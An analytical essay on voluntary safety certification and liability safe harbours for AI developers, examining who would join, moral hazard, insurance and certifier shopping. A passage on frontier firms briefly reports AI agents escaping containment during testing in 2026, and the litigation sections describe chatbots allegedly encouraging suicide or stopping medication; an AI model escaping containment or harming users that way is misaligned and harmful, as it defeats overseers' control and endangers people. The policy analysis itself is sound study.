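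Whether developers join also depends on the form of the protection. If the safe harbour cut every award by 60% instead of blocking six claims in ten, a $50 billion award would fall to $20 billion. That is still more than either company owns, so neither would gain anything in a disaster. A cap on damages would likewise be worth nothing to a developer whose assets are below the cap.

### Companies that cannot pay

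Developer B stays out largely because it is judgment-proof, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. So he may take up a dangerous activity he should have avoided, and be too careless once he starts. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

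In Shavell's model, an accident causes a loss ℓ, and its probability p(x) falls as the injurer spends more on care, x. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are smaller than ℓ instead minimises x + p(x)y. The injurer ignores the part of the loss it could not pay, so it spends too little on care.

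Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, because an injurer that takes the required care owes nothing. Suppose courts treated the certifier's standard as reasonable care. Under negligence, spending $40 million on care would free Developer B from all liability, which would be worthwhile if it had more than $4 billion in assets. Under strict liability, the same care would only lower its risk of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.4%, so it would need about $6.7 billion in assets for the spending to be worthwhile. Both figures are far below the $50 billion cost of a disaster, so liability can make a company careful even if it couldn't pay for all the harm. Developer B has only $3 billion, so the spending would not be worthwhile for it under either rule.

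If everyone knew exactly what counted as reasonable care, a careful developer would owe nothing in negligence and the safe harbour would have no liability to remove. Developer A would spend its $5 million without any scheme, because that would save it $20 million. In practice, the standard of care for AI is vague, courts make mistakes, winning a lawsuit still costs money, and some courts may apply strict liability. A developer that joins mainly gains certainty about how a court will treat it. That certainty is valuable now, but should become less so as courts decide more cases.

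The leading AI companies are much richer than the two in the example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the filing for Anthropic's 2026 public share offering, reports that the company has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. It could pay for the disaster in that example in cash. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and an AI disaster could do more than $50 billion of damage. Anthropic warns, in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic incident.

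### Weak liability and strong liability

Relying on developers' fear of lawsuits puts legislators in a dilemma.

If liability is weak, protection from it is worth little to developers. Suppose Developer A expects half of all claims against it to fail in court, with or without a certificate. Its expected liability falls to $10 million a year without the extra care and $9 million with it. Joining would then save it $6.4 million and cost it $7 million, so even Developer A would stay out and the scheme would have no members.

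If liability is strong, the reward for joining is large, but there is little need for it because developers already have reason to take care. Suppose that both developers could pay the full $50 billion. Developer B would face $500 million a year in expected liability, and spending $40 million on care would reduce that by $300 million. Developer A could save $10 million by spending $5 million on extra care. Both would therefore take this care without a certificate, but they would still want to join. The safe harbour would then relieve them of a combined $174 million a year, and the public would gain only the audits in return.

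Between these extremes, the scheme can change what a developer does, as it does for Developer A in the original example. The people at risk may still be worse off, even though a disaster becomes less likely. Before Developer A joins, it causes $100 million of expected harm a year and pays $20 million in expected compensation, so victims bear $80 million. After it joins, expected harm falls to $90 million, but expected compensation falls to $7.2 million, so victims bear $82.8 million.

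The result changes if we count only the half or so of tort payments that, by Ball's figures, reaches victims. Their losses then fall from $90 million to $86.4 million when Developer A joins. Money is also a poor substitute for not being injured, especially for people who would have died. The exchange can therefore be worthwhile, but to tell whether it is, a legislature would need to know how risky each developer is and how much it would cost to make that developer safer. The developers know most about both, and they have a reason to exaggerate the cost.

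### What developers face in court

Background liability for AI developers is growing, though courts have settled few of the important questions. In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases to be coordinated in which plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight of them, including five wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes an April ruling in which a federal judge let two suits over the same Connecticut murder-suicide continue side by side. He ruled on whether the suits duplicated each other and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

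In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide this from her doctors. OpenAI told reporters that the case was heartbreaking and involved an older version of the product. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) mentions, citing Reuters, that eight states have also sued over harm to users.

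The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are the closest to the cases a safe harbour for misuse would cover. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed five students and a teacher there. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for violent content eight months earlier. The company closed the account without telling the police, and she opened another. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that families of seven victims sued in April and thirty people who were at the school sued in September. The September plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police and that its public affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies that the team's head was involved in the decision or that public relations played any part.

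Under Ball's scheme, a certified OpenAI would have been safe from these negligence claims unless the plaintiffs could prove gross negligence or worse. The allegation about the overruled safety staff would then be central to the case, whereas under ordinary negligence law the plaintiffs could win by proving a lesser failure. But a Californian safe harbour might not have covered every claim. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia is a better place to hear them, and a Canadian court applying Canadian law would have no obvious reason to honour a Californian certificate. Claims under the laws of other American states could raise the same problem, which lowers s for any company that sells its product everywhere.

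It is less clear whether a safe harbour for misuse would cover the suicide cases. OpenAI has argued that it would not be liable for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, because his injuries resulted from, among other things, his own "misuse" of the product (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). If a court accepted that description, a safe harbour for misuse would cover many of the pending injury claims. Ball's paper is mainly about harm that malicious users do to other people's bodies and property, so legislators who based a statute on it would need to specify whether someone in distress counts as misusing a chatbot.

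The answers to several legal questions could make all these claims much stronger or weaker. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists whether a chatbot is a product or a service, whether the federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts also protects chatbots, whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, and whether courts can apply the usual tests for defective design. Lawyers also disagree about what the early cases decided. According to the National Law Review article, the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated the chatbot as a product, but according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the court left this open.

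The most useful verdict so far is a California jury's finding that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a child. In June 2026 the judge refused to overturn it, reasoning that the design of the products had caused the harm, not other users' posts. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that people suing AI companies will argue the same way. Meta expects to win on appeal, and if it does, the liability protection that comes with certification will be worth less to AI developers.

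Safety certification would not protect AI companies from much of the litigation they face, because none of the proposed safe harbours covers copyright claims. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI litigation is concentrated in intellectual property, and more than a hundred copyright cases are pending against AI companies.

The injury suits still affect the decision to join. Most involve harm to one person or a few, so a large developer can pay the claims and has to take them into account, whereas it can ignore the part of a $50 billion disaster that it could not pay for. Suppose that Developer B also runs a popular chatbot, faces $30 million a year in ordinary injury claims, and could use the safe harbour to remove 60% of them. It would save another $18 million, which would turn its loss of $16.8 million from joining into a gain of $1.2 million. The chance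 to avoid ordinary lawsuits would then bring a dangerous company into a scheme that also checks its precautions against disaster, but people with ordinary injuries would be worse off. A developer that is just as dangerous but sells only to a few businesses might have no such reason to join.

### Insurers and AI

We should not count on insurers to do much of a certifier's work, though in principle they could inspect developers and charge careless ones more. In Shavell's theory, a person with $30,000 who insures himself against a $100,000 liability pays a premium of which seven-tenths covers losses he would never have borne himself, so he may sensibly buy less cover or none. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful when insurers can see how careful they are, and less careful when insurers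 cannot. Outsiders have difficulty judging how careful an AI developer is.

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The main form removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

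A filing only gives the insurer permission to use the exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that the new standard forms are optional and that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies. Insurers that cover cyberattacks are instead adding AI to what their policies cover, though often with low limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A company with $5 million of cover might have only $500,000 of it available for AI losses. The magazine also cites an executive at Aon, an insurance broker, who thinks the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from the same error by one AI provider.

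Losing insurance affects rich and poor developers differently. A rich developer without cover risks its own money in every lawsuit, which makes a safe harbour more attractive. A poor developer still has little to lose, and now no insurer requires it to take precautions as a condition of cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal" when they could be setting standards for it.

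The exclusions also affect businesses that use AI. Bloomberg Law suggests that these businesses ask AI vendors to take on some of the risk by contract. Such a customer might prefer a certified developer, which would raise the other benefits in the decision rule. But the customer would care most about the losses its own policy no longer covers, which may have little to do with catastrophe.

### The argument that the dangerous developers stay out

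The central objection to voluntary certification runs as follows.

1. A developer will join only if the certificate is worth more to it than it costs.
2. For the most dangerous developers, the certificate is worth less than it costs.
3. Nothing else makes those developers take the same care.
4. Those developers account for most of the danger.
5. Therefore, most of the danger remains even when everyone who wants to join has joined.

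The claim that developers join only when it pays is roughly right for companies. Some managers will join at a loss because they think it is right, or because their company's identity depends on being careful. But we would expect those companies to be fairly careful already, so their membership does little to answer the objection.

Dangerous developers do not always gain least from joining, because danger increases expected liability and therefore what a developer can save. Developer B would save about twice as much as Developer A by joining, and stays out only because its costs are six times as high. Whether a dangerous developer would join therefore depends on why it is dangerous. If it has neglected an inexpensive precaution, like the tugboat owners who didn't fit a radio, the extra care costs little and it has a good reason to join. If the danger comes from how it makes money, for instance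 by releasing models before rivals do or by giving AI agents wide access to customers' computers, the cost of care includes lost business. By thezvi's account, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day. If a certifier's demands cost a company of that size a tenth of one day's revenue, it would lose more than the safe harbour is worth to Developer A in a year.

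Who joins also depends on how strict the certifier is. The objection assumes a strict certifier, which drives dangerous developers away. If the certifier required only its $2 million fee, Developer A would gain $10 million a year by joining and Developer B would gain $16 million, because Developer B has more liability to get rid of. A lax scheme therefore appeals most to the most dangerous developers. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and it also occurs in health insurance when sick people are the keenest to buy it. A lax scheme gives dangerous developers legal protection without making them any safer, so a sudden rise in its popularity with reckless companies would be a bad sign.

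Dangerous developers who stay out of the scheme still have some reasons to be careful, because they can lose lawsuits, customers and staff. Kalkar and colleagues report that from 2028 Illinois will also require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, whether or not they seek certification. But some of the harm from a developer's carelessness falls on its competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want careless ones in the scheme, but that doesn't give the careless ones a reason to join.

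Evidence from voluntary programmes in other industries can show whether companies sort themselves this way. The developers that stay out could account for most of the danger from AI, depending on who they are.

### Open-weight, foreign and small developers

Developers that release their models' weights may be unable to meet the standard however much they spend. Ball acknowledges in a footnote that they often cannot monitor how people use their models. They also cannot guarantee that other safeguards will stay in place, because anyone with the weights can remove them, often with little computing power. Ball thinks the benefits of these models probably outweigh the additional risk at present, but accepts that this could change.

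If a certifier requires monitoring, these developers cannot join, but if it drops the requirement, the scheme protects them from liability for misuse they cannot detect. They may also have less to fear from lawsuits, since a victim may find it hard to prove which downloaded model a criminal used. The objection is most convincing here because capable models could remain available to anyone, with no certifier checking the developer and no practical way to recall the product.

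Whether a foreign developer would join depends largely on how much of its property a court can reach. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is based in a country whose courts will not enforce American judgments, and has only $200 million in the United States. If it has a 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster, its expected liability is $2 million a year, which is no more than the audit fee, so it is judgment-proof despite its wealth. A foreign developer with large sales to American businesses has more reason to join, because it has revenue to lose and its customers may ask for a certificate.

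A small developer may find the audit too expensive. A start-up with $50 million in assets and the same 1% risk has an expected liability of $500,000 a year, so even complete immunity would not be worth the $2 million audit. A certifier could charge small companies less, but it would still have little to offer them, because the law already limits what they can lose to what they own. But many small companies build products on someone else's model, and those products may be much less dangerous than this invented example assumes, so it would not matter very much if these companies stayed out of a scheme designed to prevent catastrophes.

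### The few companies at the frontier

Supporters of certification can reply that the scheme would cover the most capable models if the few leading firms joined, even if hundreds of smaller developers stayed out. Ball observes that a small number of firms build frontier systems, and he expects new and dangerous capabilities to appear there first. Those firms also have the most to lose in court and the most customers who might value a certificate. On this view, Developer B is unlike the companies that matter, because it could cause a $50 billion disaster but has only $3 billion in assets.

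This is a strong reply, at least while only a few developers have the most dangerous capabilities. But Ball himself notes that capabilities become much cheaper within about a year, so other developers will soon have what today's frontier models can do. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its filing that the wider industry may not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that Anthropic's own precautions cannot remove.

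The events of 2026 support the reply in one way. The AI agents that escaped during testing and training came from leading laboratories, the kind of company that designers of a frontier scheme would most want to enrol. Even a scheme limited to those laboratories would have covered the developers whose agents escaped.

But Ball's safe harbour does not cover such escapes, so s is zero for this kind of accident. A developer that improves its containment (the barriers that keep a model inside its testing environment) would save whatever it expects to lose in lawsuits over escapes, with or without a certificate. The reward for joining is therefore the same for developers with poor containment as for those with excellent containment, provided the certifier accepts both.

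This has some merit, because the victims keep their right to sue and the developer keeps all its existing reasons to prevent an escape. But ordinary liability may not give it very strong reasons. If a break-in causes lost business and repair bills but no injury or property damage, the victims may face the same obstacle Ana did when a swindler took her savings.

The scheme could still improve containment indirectly. Ball's certifiers would examine the whole company, including how it treats models it uses only internally, so they could refuse to certify a developer with weak barriers around its experiments. The developer would then have to fix the barriers to get protection from its customers' lawsuits. This would work only if that protection were worth more to the developer than all the precautions the certifier demanded, including those the safe harbour does not reward. A company with a popular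 chatbot and dozens of injury suits might accept those terms, but a laboratory that keeps its most powerful models for its own research would have much less reason to, because it has few customers who could sue.

The wider protection in the 2025 versions of SB 813 would probably not have covered these escapes either, because it required a certificate already in force. Kierans and colleagues point out that AI can be dangerous while still in development, before anyone outside the company uses it. A model that escaped during training would probably not have had a certificate yet, so its developer would have had no protection to lose.

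## Whether legal protection makes certified developers less careful

Fear of lawsuits is one reason developers take precautions beyond those a certifier requires. A safe harbour rewards certified developers by reducing that fear, so they may take fewer of these precautions. Economists call this risk moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss.

### How protection changes the amount of care

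A company that must pay for the harm it causes, and cares only about money, will add precautions as long as each one saves more in damages than it costs. It would, for example, spend $1 million on a precaution that prevents $3 million of expected damages. If a safe harbour removes three-quarters of its liability, the same precaution saves the company only $750,000, so it leaves the precaution out, even though it would still prevent $3 million of expected harm to other people.

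The certificate counters this by setting a minimum level of care. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer spending x million dollars a year on care causes 400/x million dollars of expected harm, and that it is strictly liable and rich enough to pay. Without a scheme, it minimises the cost of care plus expected damages, x + 400/x, by spending $20 million. The safe harbour changes the sum to x + 100/x, so the developer would spend only $10 million unless the certificate required more. If we ignore audit fees, the outcome depends on the standard as follows.

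| Care the certificate requires | Developer's choice | Spending on care | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | – | $20m | $20m |
| $5m | Joins | $10m | $40m |
| $15m | Joins | $15m | $27m |
| $25m | Joins | $25m | $16m |
| $40m | Stays out | $20m | $20m |

The scheme makes this developer more careful only if the certificate requires it to spend more than the $20 million it would have spent anyway. The certifier can't require much more than $37 million, because the developer would then be better off staying out. A requirement between those figures reduces harm, while one below $20 million increases it. Once a developer has joined, nobody can observe what it would have spent without the scheme.

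### The Judiciary Committee's objection

In *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that the March 2025 text of SB 813 would make certified developers less careful. It wrote that they would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks or to do more than the certificate required, which it called a "check-the-box" approach to safety. The committee also argued that no certifier can anticipate every risk of a complex system that operates in open-ended settings and keeps learning. If so, some of the most valuable precautions will be ones nobody had thought of when the certifier wrote its standard.

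The bill's defence also covered deployers, the businesses that put a certified product to use. The operator in the committee's self-driving example could have kept its faulty cars off the road, whatever the developer knew, but the defence gave it less reason to. Since the defence applied to every claim except intentional misconduct, the committee expected deployers to avoid examining certified products too closely. A deployer that never looked for a danger could hardly have intended the harm. The protection would then discourage companies from finding risks as well as fixing them.

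The committee's other example was a certified companion chatbot that encourages its users to kill themselves. The users' families could not sue the developer, even though SB 243, another bill before the Legislature that year, would have given them that right.

The Consumer Attorneys of California objected for a different reason. Courts can already give a developer credit for meeting good standards, so the group's argument implies that a safe harbour matters mostly when the certifier has done its job badly.

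This would be a very good argument if courts reliably recognised reasonable care.

### When courts are unsure what reasonable care is

Ball expects that without a new system of governance, judges and juries with no particular expertise in AI will write the first substantive standards for it, on whichever topics their cases happen to raise. Most tort suits end in dismissal or settlement, so they leave few precedents, and courts have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Ball worries that a single bad ruling could set the American AI industry back by months.

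Richard Craswell and John Calfee studied how legal uncertainty affects care in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). A company that might lose in court despite being careful may take more care than is sensible, because extra care makes it less likely to lose. But the chance of winning despite being careless gives a company less reason to take care. Either effect can be larger, depending on how uncertain the law is.

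An invented example shows both. A developer can take little, reasonable or excessive care. One court always recognises carelessness but is unsure exactly how much care is enough. The other court's rulings are erratic and depend only slightly on how careful the developer was.

| | Little care | Reasonable care | Excessive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $0 | $5m | $8m |
| Expected harm | $20m | $10m | $9m |
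| Chance of losing in the unsure court | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Developer's total cost there | $20m | $10m | $8.9m |
| Chance of losing in the erratic court | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Developer's total cost there | $8m | $8.5m | $10.7m |

The developer takes excessive care if it faces the unsure court, spending $3 million to prevent $1 million of harm, and little care if it faces the erratic court. If a certifier offered complete liability protection in exchange for reasonable care, the developer's total cost would be $5 million. That is less than it could achieve in either court, so it would join and take the right amount of care.

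A safe harbour can therefore improve care even when the certifier's standard is good, contrary to what the Consumer Attorneys suggest. But the improvement depends entirely on the certifier. If the certifier required little care, the developer would take little care, and expected harm would be $20 million whichever court heard the case.

An AI developer taking excessive care might release a chatbot that refuses ordinary medical questions, or never release a useful model. Some people would accept much of this to lower the risk of a catastrophe, but erratic verdicts are an unreliable way to get extra care because they may instead lead developers to take too little.

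### Heightened care and the threat of losing protection

Supporters of certification can reply that the certifier should require more care than the law does. Ball wants certified developers to meet a heightened standard of care, and the March 2025 bill used the same phrase. In the first example, a certificate that requires $25 million of care leaves the public safer even though the developer has less to fear from lawsuits.

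That reply works for precautions a certifier can specify and check, but less well for judgement. An engineer may notice something odd about a model the week after its annual audit, and no standard will cover how long she should investigate it. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that people in Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts about safety. The failure was in governance rather than in a legal shield, so it supports the committee's worry about checklists more than its worry about immunity. Kierans and colleagues themselves think a liability cap like the one for American nuclear power could persuade AI laboratories to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily.

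Another reply is that a careless developer can lose its protection. In the first example, a developer whose certificate requires $25 million of care has a total cost of $29 million a year, compared with $40 million outside the scheme, so losing the certificate for a year would cost it $11 million. Suppose it secretly skips a required precaution that costs $3 million. If this creates a one in ten chance of losing the certificate for a year, the expected penalty is $1.1 million, which is less than the developer saves. If the chance is one in two, the expected penalty is $5.5 million, which is more than it saves. The threat of revocation therefore mainly deters developers from skipping precautions that a certifier is likely to check.

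Revocation may also come too late. Three advocacy groups that opposed the March 2025 bill pointed out that a developer would keep its defence even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate when the accident happened. Ball's exception for recklessness, deceit and gross negligence handles this better because it applies to the accident itself. But it still protects a developer against victims' claims if the developer carelessly omits a sensible safeguard without being grossly negligent, and most disputes about care involve lapses of that kind.

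### Liability, regulation or both

Certification with a safe harbour replaces some liability with a form of regulation. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two on four considerations: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to administer.

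For AI, some considerations favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know much more about their models than officials do, which favours liability because it lets developers choose the precautions. The possibility of damage greater than a company's assets favours regulation, as does harm that victims cannot trace, such as fraud by someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer. It is harder to tell which approach administrative cost favours, because audits cost money every year, whereas lawsuits are expensive but happen only after someone has been hurt.

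In a 1983 working paper, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he finds that it is generally best to use both regulation and liability. Neither produces the right amount of care by itself, because regulators know too little about the risks, while companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. If only one is used, either could turn out to be the better choice.

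Suppose a certifier sets one standard for ten developers. It cannot tell which of them is unusually dangerous, so it chooses a level that suits a typical developer. The dangerous developer may know its own risk, and if it remains liable, it has a reason to do more than the standard requires. A strong safe harbour removes that reason. No developer is then subject to both the standard and full liability, because certification removes most of the liability and developers outside the scheme don't have to meet the standard.

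### How the answer depends on the protection and the harm

An affirmative defence like the one in the March 2025 bill creates the most moral hazard, because once a developer is certified, taking more care does not further reduce its liability for the claims that the defence blocks.

A rebuttable presumption of due care may even make developers more careful. Suppose that a careful developer loses 20% of its lawsuits and a careless one loses 80%. The presumption might lower the careful developer's figure to 5% but the careless developer's only to 75%, because plaintiffs can usually find evidence against a company that was careless. The difference would grow from 60 percentage points to 70, so a developer would gain more by being careful. This is optimistic, because if plaintiffs need internal documents to overcome the presumption, a developer may tell its staff not to write their warnings down.

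A cap on damages weakens a developer's incentive to prevent large accidents but not small ones. Under a $1 billion cap, a developer would want to prevent a $50 billion disaster only as much as a $1 billion one, and it would gain nothing from a precaution that reduced the damage from $50 billion to $5 billion. Ball's suggestion of protecting developers only below a threshold would instead weaken the incentive to prevent small accidents. With a $500 million threshold, a developer would owe nothing for $499 million of damage but might owe the full amount for $501 million. It would therefore have equally strong reasons to keep an incident from growing and to dispute the estimate of the damage.

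The enacted SB 813 creates hardly any moral hazard, because a jury that hears about a developer's audit can still find the developer careless.

Ball's safe harbour covers only misuse by customers, so a certified developer would have less reason to watch for customers planning fraud but would keep its reasons to contain its experimental models.

Ball defends this by imagining a world in which people are still basically apes until someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers full human intelligence. The person who sells the water surely shouldn't be liable for everything anyone ever does with that intelligence, but negligence law would hold her liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. She also has no idea what her customers are planning, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers can often see a suspicious request and refuse it. Excusing the developer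 may also leave nobody with an effective reason to prevent the harm, since a criminal who misuses the model often can't be found or has no money.

Ball's better argument is that plaintiffs tend to pursue the defendant with the most money, whether or not it was most at fault. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus carelessly and hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even though the business might have been able to prevent the accident at much lower cost. Protecting the developer could then improve safety by making the business more careful, provided the business remained liable. SB 813 met this condition only after its April 2025 amendment.

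### When pilots lost the right to sue

Small aircraft provide some evidence that care can shift in this way. By the early 1990s, American manufacturers faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended their liability for most accidents involving planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) examines how accidents changed when a plane passed that age.

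Helland and Tabarrok started with records of over 210,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They drew a sample of 20,000, half of which had been in an accident, and reweighted it to match the whole fleet. The manufacturer had designed each plane long before its liability ended, so any change in safety had to come from the pilots and owners. Controlling for age, model and year, they estimated that losing the right to sue the manufacturer reduced the chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. They got almost the same result from planes that turned 18 after the law passed. When they pretended that the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. A comparison of only 17- and 19-year-old planes suggested a 15% fall, but this was not statistically significant.

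Pilots seem to have become more cautious. The share of flying done at night fell by about two-thirds, from an already low level, and owners retired some of their older planes. Helland and Tabarrok had data on seat belts, inspections and flight plans only for planes that had crashed, and careful pilots presumably crash less. So they looked at accidents that the authorities blamed only on the weather, because these should happen to careful and careless pilots at more similar rates. In these accidents, pilots without the right to sue were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed flight plans and had their planes inspected.

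It is less clear whether major accidents became rarer. The 2008 paper found a decline only in minor accidents, and the decline was so large that Helland and Tabarrok gave the result little weight. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok about the later published version, reports that all accidents fell by 13.6% and that major accidents without mechanical failure also declined.

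These results do not show that companies stay careful when the law protects them, because the study deliberately held manufacturers' care constant. In Helland and Tabarrok's theoretical model, moving liability from manufacturers to customers makes customers more careful and manufacturers less careful, with an uncertain effect on accidents. The Judiciary Committee likewise predicted that legal protection would make AI developers less careful.

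Businesses that deploy AI are the closest counterpart to the pilots. A company that could no longer recover its losses from the developer might test an AI agent more thoroughly or give it access to fewer accounts. But pilots also risked their own lives, and Helland and Tabarrok warn that aviation is heavily regulated and gives its customers plenty of safety information. A pilot can reduce the risk by cancelling a night flight, but a bystander injured by someone else's AI system has no similar option. Pilots' associations had also lobbied hard for the 1994 law because manufacturers were leaving the market, so the people who lost the right to sue had largely wanted to give it up in exchange for keeping manufacturers in business.

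The timing of the protection also differs. Aircraft manufacturers remained liable for the first 18 years of a plane's life, so they still had good reason to design new planes safely. An AI certificate would protect a developer when its product is new, which is when people know least about its dangers.

### When military patients could not sue

Military medicine is a more direct test because it shows what the protected people themselves did. Active-duty American service members treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for malpractice. Their relatives can, and so can anyone in the military health system who is treated at a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate the effect of immunity.

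The researchers compared active-duty patients treated on base, where they could not sue, with those treated off base, where they could. They used patients who were not on active duty to account for ordinary differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Using both methods, the researchers found that immunity reduced inpatient care by about 5%. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%.

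Immunity therefore changed what doctors did, but Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients in deaths, hospital readmissions or the other outcomes they examined. This is probably because doctors had been ordering some tests mainly to protect themselves. In the published paper, Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive", and according to the NBER summary, the findings about patients' health are not conclusive. Military doctors are also more likely than others to be salaried, and active-duty patients are unusually healthy, according to the same summary.

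This is decent evidence that fear of lawsuits leads people to take some wasteful precautions, and AI developers probably take some too. A safe harbour might let them drop a few pointless warnings without harming anyone. But a salaried doctor earns nothing extra by skipping a test, while an AI company that skips one may release its model before its rivals do. Protecting the company from lawsuits would remove one reason for caution and leave a strong commercial reason to hurry.

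Excessive cuts to testing would also be harder to detect at an AI company than in medicine. Researchers can check whether doctors order too few tests by comparing deaths and readmissions among millions of patients. A developer that ran 22% fewer tests for dangerous capabilities might have no serious accident for years, whether or not the missing tests mattered.

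## Whether the certifiers can be trusted

A certifier is supposed to notice when a developer drops tests it ought to run. But in a voluntary scheme, the developer usually chooses and pays its certifier and decides how much the certifier can see.

### Choosing one's own examiner

Ball wants certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Competition on cost is risky because the safe harbour is the same whichever certifier grants it. A developer that wants only the legal protection will go to the certifier that asks the least of it.

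The developer in the earlier invented example had a total cost of $29 million a year when its certificate required $25 million of care. If it moves to a certifier that requires only $15 million, its cost falls to about $22 million, while expected harm to other people rises from $16 million to $27 million. The strict certifier loses a client and can win it back only by requiring less care.

Customers could prevent this if they knew which certifiers were strict. A hospital might pay more for an AI system that a strict certifier had approved, and developers would then have a reason to seek out strict certifiers. But Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit ratings that banks bought for their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one government-designated agency could try another, and investors relied on ratings that hid the risk of subprime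 mortgages. Many of those investors were professionals with a lot of money at stake, so we should not expect a hospital's purchasing department to do much better.

Website privacy seals are a closer parallel, because companies chose whether to buy them. TRUSTe, an American organisation, certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. The economist Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, checked TRUSTe's certified sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, which ran automated tests for spam and unwanted software on hundreds of thousands of sites. About 2.5% of all tested sites were untrustworthy, compared with 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, which are the most likely to want a seal. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements,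 and the sites that carried it were slightly safer than average.

Edelman measured spam and bad downloads, but TRUSTe certified privacy policies, so a site could fail his test and still deserve the seal. His figures also don't show that the seal made any site worse. They do fit the prediction that a lax certificate appeals most to companies with bad practices to hide, and a visitor looking for a safe site would have done better to avoid those with the seal.

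In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought a case against TRUSTe. TRUSTe had told the public that it re-examined every certified company each year. According to the FTC, it skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled and paid $200,000. Nobody could have told from a seal whether the yearly check had taken place. An AI certifier could skip work in the same way, and its clients would have no reason to complain.

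### Revoking a certifier's licence

Ball's remedy is to put the clients at risk too, since they all lose their protection if the government revokes their certifier's licence.

Suppose the developer in the example saves about $7 million a year by moving to the lax certifier. If the government revoked that certifier's licence and left the developer unprotected for a year, the developer would lose about $18 million. The threat of revocation would therefore keep it with the strict certifier only if it thought the chance of revocation was more than about 40% a year. If it could get a new certificate from a rival within three months, it would be better off with lax certifiers even if the government revoked its certifier's licence every year.

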